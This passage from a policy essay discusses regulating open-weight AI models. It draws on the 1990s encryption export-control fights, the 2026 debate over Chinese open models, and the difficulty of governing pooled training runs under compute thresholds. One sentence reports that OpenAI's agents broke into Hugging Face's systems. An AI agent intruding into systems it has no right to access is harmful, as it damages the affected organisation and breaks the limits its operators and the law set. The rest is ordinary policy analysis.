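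Moonshot tried something similar by removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on the company's own test, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5 per cent. The reduction was modest, perhaps because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Biology may be easier to separate from a model's other skills. In either case, the developer has to act before release, while an authority can still check the work.

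### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop software from crossing its borders. In the early 1990s its arms export rules listed encryption programs as munitions. Sending one abroad required a licence from the State Department, and posting it on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it. Companies could readily export only products with weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using idle time on ordinary computers.

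Export controls on encryption failed against individuals almost immediately. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which the rules allowed anyone to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

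Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government moved most of the controls to the Commerce Department. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. It called the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and no court could review their refusals.

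The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, in January 2000, the government relaxed the rules to let people put publicly available encryption source code online after notifying the authorities. It did so partly because of the lawsuits, but also because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing business, and online shopping needed secure connections. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling.

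Some of this carries over to AI. A government that blocks American weights while equally good Chinese ones are available mostly hurts American developers. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 took account of this by exempting published weights from its controls. As with PGP, no export rule can recall a file that is already abroad.

The comparison with encryption fails because AI models are much harder to make. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but training a model like K3 takes a very large cluster and a lot of money. Few developers can do that, so a government that can enforce rules on all of them can control the supply. K3 is also too large to smuggle out as a book, since it would fill about 780 million pages at 2,000 bytes a page. Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread helped defenders more clearly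 than the spread of hacking or biological skills would.

It is an open question whether the Constitution protects the publication of model weights. The panel in Bernstein's case stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and it did not extend its ruling to all software. No human writes or reads weights in that way, although a court might still protect them. A law with clear criteria, a short deadline and a right of appeal would at least avoid the faults that the panel found in the encryption rules.

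### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this an urgent political question. The day after its launch, Dean Ball called open models ungovernable once published. Ball, who now worked for OpenAI, had argued alongside Ramakrishnan for rules aimed at large developers. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026), he opposed an outright ban on Chinese open models. He suggested instead that federal agencies issue enough vague guidance to make every regulated company avoid them. That would probably work on banks and hospitals, which fear their regulators, but it would also give officials the kind of unchecked discretion that the judges in Bernstein's case objected to.

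The White House was considering restrictions of its own. It preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It had still not decided in December, when Amazon was presenting its open model Ergo as an American alternative. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that Amazon's customers feared new rules would block Chinese models or make companies disclose that they used them.

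Microsoft organised the open letter of 24 July in response, and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms use advanced AI cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for faults. They also argue that hosted models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on only a few of them would concentrate the risk of failure. Since attackers will use advanced AI anyway, they say, defenders need models of comparable ability.

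There is some evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. In the same article, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

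Anthropic was the only large American developer of hosted models that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a company statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He pointed out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right about enforcement, since such a ban would be easy to apply to the companies that pose the least danger. Amodei proposed compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or hosted.

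Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of hosted models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, which the White House adviser David Sacks says could become regulatory capture. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips or hosting, and cheap open models increase demand for both. OpenAI also signed, though The New York Times reported that the company was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models.

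Gomes makes a less commercial case against restriction. Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have suitable chips. If governments restrict open weights and offer nothing in return, he argues, people in countries that can't train their own models will turn to foreign services, smuggled chips and informal copies. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might not fall. He would allow open release and build the checks into chips.

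His evidence shows that people look for substitutes, but not that the danger stays the same. In a Gartner survey he cites, 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI tools. Those tools are largely hosted services, and the survey provides little evidence about weapons. A would-be attacker can switch to another model only if someone has released one that is good enough. The chip-based checks he favours are also years away.

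The strongest reply to the open letter is that protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which the signatories want, would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Their approach is sensible for fraud, where the authorities can learn from early cases, but if a model could help a novice start a pandemic, the first demonstration might kill millions. Amodei notes that defending against a new virus can take years even when all goes well. If the law can never restrict release, an authority that finds such an ability in testing cannot stop the developer from publishing the model.

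A power to delay a model's publication can be justified even if disaster is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model brings $2 billion of benefits a year, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that it makes a $500 billion disaster possible. Six months of testing would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. If the tests catch a dangerous model four times out of five, they prevent an expected loss of $4 billion, so the delay is worth it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they prevent an expected loss of only $400 million, and the developer should publish at once. The break-even point is 1 in 400. The chance is surely far lower for most open models, which is a good reason to exempt them.

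The developer can offer the model as a hosted service during those six months, so the public loses only part of the benefit. But the delay achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need Beijing's agreement. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China is vulnerable to them too. Without that agreement, an American rule on release would apply to Amazon and Meta but not to Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the strongest open model.

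## Training and ownership spread across many parties

China could make Moonshot delay a release because Moonshot is one company with an office in Beijing. Some AI projects have no such obvious target for an order. Strangers on several continents have already trained models together on their own hardware, and a few start-ups want contributors to own the models they help train.

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" loosely for arrangements that cause different legal problems. In the simplest, one company trains a model at several of its own data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Companies usually do this to get enough electricity, since few places can supply several gigawatts to one site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a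 dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. An inspector looking for one giant building may overlook part of such a run, but the owner is as easy to identify, fine and stop as if the run used a single site.

Many owners can pool their hardware for a single training run. Such a run is harder to detect because each contribution looks small, and harder to stop because it continues when any one contributor leaves. Some contributors are also outside the authority's jurisdiction.

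Shared ownership of the finished model is separate from shared training. A group of universities could jointly own a model that they trained in one rented data centre, while a pooled training run can end with one company publishing the weights. Shared ownership makes it harder to trace and punish those responsible, because it may be unclear who has to comply and the owners may have little money between them.

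### Why training needed one building

To train a model on many machines, a developer usually gives each group of machines a copy of the model and a different part of the data. After every batch, the groups average their proposed changes to the weights, so that all copies stay identical. Data centres have cables fast enough for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, one exchange would take

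2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last more than 5,000 years.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which the sites talk to each other much less often. Each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps and only then reports how far its weights have moved. In a simple version, if *w* stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and *w*₁ to *w*ᵣ for the weights that *r* sites have reached by the end of it, the new shared weights are

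*w* − *α* × [(*w* − *w*₁) + … + (*w* − *w*ᵣ)] / *r*

With *α* set to 1, this is just the average of the copies.

Developers also compress the messages. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 for its position. This reduced 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later messages. In a typical round, the participants computed for 20 minutes and spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

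Spreading training across sites makes the model perform worse, because copies that train separately diverge. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, which nobody has tested, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### The record so far

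The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with contributors it had approved beforehand. Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented pooled run by compute, and contributors were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a smaller run that used mostly consumer graphics cards. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, both 2026 runs, come from the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

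| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at a time, with 112 H100 chips |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, up to 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines over 40 days |

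0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. That would be a record for parameters, though not necessarily for compute.

An open project does not necessarily use shared hardware, though the two are easily confused. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens on 1 December. The run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Anyone can follow it live, but the computing was a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife.

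Pooled runs are well behind the frontier. Covenant-72B scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used roughly a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the compute gap to some very capable models is smaller, perhaps 200 times or less.

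Whether pooled training runs are catching up with frontier runs depends on the period measured. Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. But in the 15 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the compute of the largest pooled run grew eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than frontier runs. Pooled runs would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one.

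### Ten thousand graphics cards

If a consumer graphics card performs 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, it performs about 9.5 × 10^20 in a year, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 10,600 cards running for a year. That speed is realistic. The Pluralis-8B training run processed about 170,000 tokens a second on 330 machines, or about 2.7 × 10^13 operations a second per machine. The true figure per machine was probably higher, since the machines were not all connected at once. The whole network would have needed about 36 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

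If splitting the work over so many sites requires six times as much compute, matching a model that one data centre trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 64,000 cards.

Electricity records would reveal little. Assuming half a kilowatt per computer, 10,600 computers would draw 5.3 megawatts in total, but each home would add only as much as a small heater. Even for whole buildings, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing as AI training. Sales records wouldn't help much either, because many participants would already own a card they bought for games, whereas a single buyer ordering 10,000 cards would be easier to notice.

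Recruitment is much more visible, because an official can read any advertisement for participants and sign up. Running one of these computers all year uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $660 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some enthusiasts would donate that much, but a project that needs thousands of people for a year will probably have to advertise and pay them. It will also have to keep replacing those who leave. Pluralis-8B, for example, recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days.

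Home computers are also an inefficient way to reach 10^25. About 800 data-centre chips like those in the earlier examples would do the same work in a year, and 100 owners with eight chips each could supply them. Covenant-72B was trained this way, and each participant was asked to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. An authority therefore has more reason to track server owners than gamers, and a chip register would list the servers.

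### A limit per cluster or per run

A rule can limit how much computing power somebody has in one place or how much computing goes into one model. President Biden's executive order did both. Its reporting threshold for clusters applied only to very fast machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, so it would not have covered a training run pooled over the internet. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applied to a model wherever the training took place. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, as Pistillo and Villalobos note.

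A limit per run therefore formally covers pooled training, but an inspector can't check it by looking at one participant's machines. A limit per cluster is easier to check because the inspector only has to count the chips in a room, which is possible even when they are switched off.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and require supervision of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. All three pooled runs in the table were above the approval threshold, and Marin's was above the threshold for a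 ban.

The draft also defined chips that work together over a network as one cluster, however far apart they are. This prohibited unregistered pooled runs, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that it would have been hard to enforce, because anyone found with a small group of chips could deny that it was part of a larger cluster. MIRI has since added a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

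Such a low limit would affect many universities and medium-sized companies. They can afford sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and all of them would have to admit inspectors. The limit makes sense for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be excessive for a law that only requires developers to file a report.

Enforcing a limit on each training run also requires somebody to add up the contributions. Cloud companies could do some of this if they pooled their records, and Seferis and Fist propose a way for them to detect jobs that a customer has split to avoid regulation. But Kryś and colleagues note that sites that rarely exchange data leave a fainter pattern. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes.

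In an openly pooled training run, the coordinator already tracks contributions. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that measured whether each contribution improved the model and chose which ones to use. The law could reasonably require the coordinator to report the total contributed, and require contributors only to check that the run is registered before they join, much as commercial buyers would check that a model is registered under Hadfield's registry.

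### Finding a developer

Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. This rule can be applied to Covenant-72B, which a company called Covenant AI published under its own name. The model would count as general-purpose under the Commission's test if someone placed it on the EU market, because it generates text and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP.

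Triggers based on a company's size work badly for pooled training. A volunteer network has no revenue, so it could never become a "large frontier developer" in California or New York, however capable its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger would probably miss it too, because the participants supply their own hardware. New York's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert, but the group would still need $500 million in revenue. A compute threshold is the better trigger, though it is difficult to choose who should bear the legal duties.

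That choice is hardest when a group governs itself through tokens, digital units on a blockchain whose holders can vote on what the group does. An American court has dealt with one such group in finance. In 2021 the company bZeroX transferred control of its trading platform to token holders, who later called themselves Ooki DAO. One founder had told users that regulators would then be unable to force the company to comply, because it would have given everything to the community.

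The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the company and its two founders $250,000 in September 2022 and sued Ooki DAO at the same time. The group had no address, so the judge let the agency deliver the lawsuit through the help chat on the group's website and a post in its forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the group. In June 2023 the court held that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading, and ordered the group and the companies hosting its website to shut the site down.

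The case shows that a group with no owner, office or staff can still be sued, but collecting a fine from anonymous token holders is harder. The court could more easily shut down the website, which depended on ordinary companies, than the trading programs, which ran on a public blockchain. A default judgment is also weak precedent, because the judge heard no defence from the group itself.

The agency had treated everyone who voted with their tokens as a member. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from participating in governance. In an AI network, the same approach could punish someone who voted for a safety test and spare someone who ignored the vote.

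### Making one member pay for all

Joint liability lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any one of the people responsible, so an authority that fined 10,600 contributors a total of $10 million would need to find only one wealthy enough to pay. Without joint liability, it would have to find all of them and collect less than $1,000 from each.

In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that Lido DAO, another token-governed group, was a general partnership, which would make each partner liable for its debts. The judge found that the claimant had alleged enough about three investment firms' role in running the group for them to count as partners, but dismissed the claim against a fourth investor. This early ruling did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

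An AI network with investors who help run it and hope to profit could face the same argument. The argument probably would not apply to volunteers who lend their graphics cards to train a free model, because a partnership is a business that its members own together for profit. Making volunteers liable for everything the model later does would be harsh and would mostly deter people with something to lose. Holding them liable for knowingly joining an unregistered training run would be fairer, though proving what thousands of people knew would take a lot of work.

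### Coordinators, funders and programmers

For now, it is more practical to regulate the few people on whom a pooled run depends. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, and the 2026 runs were not either. During Covenant-72B, somebody changed the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and changed another setting when progress stalled. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company that can close an account. The run could have moved to another provider, but the move would have caused some disruption.

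One company, Pluralis Research, controls which machines can join the Pluralis-8B network, although the model looks more decentralised because each participant held only one of its seven parts. The company's Authorizer service admits machines, checks their software and assigns them to a part of the model. A regulator could require the company to verify who is joining, or order it to admit nobody.

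Avraham and colleagues hope to build networks from which no participant can extract the complete weights, so that the model's value stays with those who trained it. If that works, the model would in one respect be easier to control than an open-weight model, because people could use it only through the network. As long as one company controls admission to the network, an authority can give that company orders. If the participants run the admission service themselves, there may be nobody who can switch the model off.

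Funders are also fairly easy to find. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and a gift of computing on the scale of Marin's comes from an identifiable donor with assets. A duty to confirm that a large run is registered before paying for it would be a small burden for a foundation or an investor, but it would not affect networks that pay contributors in their own tokens.

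People who only write the software are poorly placed to carry legal duties, because they can't see who runs published code or for what purpose. In the United States, a duty on publishing it might also face the objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. The courts' treatment of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, suggests where the law may draw the line between writing software and running a service. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the US Treasury could not impose sanctions on the parts of the program that nobody could alter, because nobody owned them. But in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the program's developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutors could treat Storm as somebody who ran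 a service, and a regulator would want to treat an AI network's coordinator the same way.

### Whether this defeats control of compute

Soon after o1 appeared, Dean Ball argued in his Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds would probably fail for any rule that imposed real costs on developers, and that decentralised training was a further complication. Ansari warns that within a decade, authorities could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training if decentralised methods keep improving. He also cites a broader objection from a scholar named Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing that nobody could govern without controlling all of it.

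Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so an authority can watch those companies' purchases. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can adopt any improvement that comes out of pooled networks. Those companies would still have far more chips to use it on.

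The size of past volunteer projects supports Heim and Pilz for now. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that the network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days if its computers had been able to train a model at their full measured speed. That is above the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one. A network with about $30 billion of hardware, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI expects pooled training to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade.

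Pooled training is a distant problem for a threshold of 10^26, but open networks have already passed the treaty limit of 10^22, and Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of the 10^24 limit. The operators of these networks advertised them, so inspectors could have found them. A treaty would also have to deal with people who don't disclose their training. For these cases, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and examining financial records.

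Reinforcement learning may become a problem for regulators sooner, because separate machines can produce the model's attempts at tasks with little communication. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and the machines that produced the attempts did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights. A network that starts from a published model doesn't have to repeat its pretraining, so it could add a dangerous skill with too little compute to make anyone in the network a provider under the European Commission's one-third rule.
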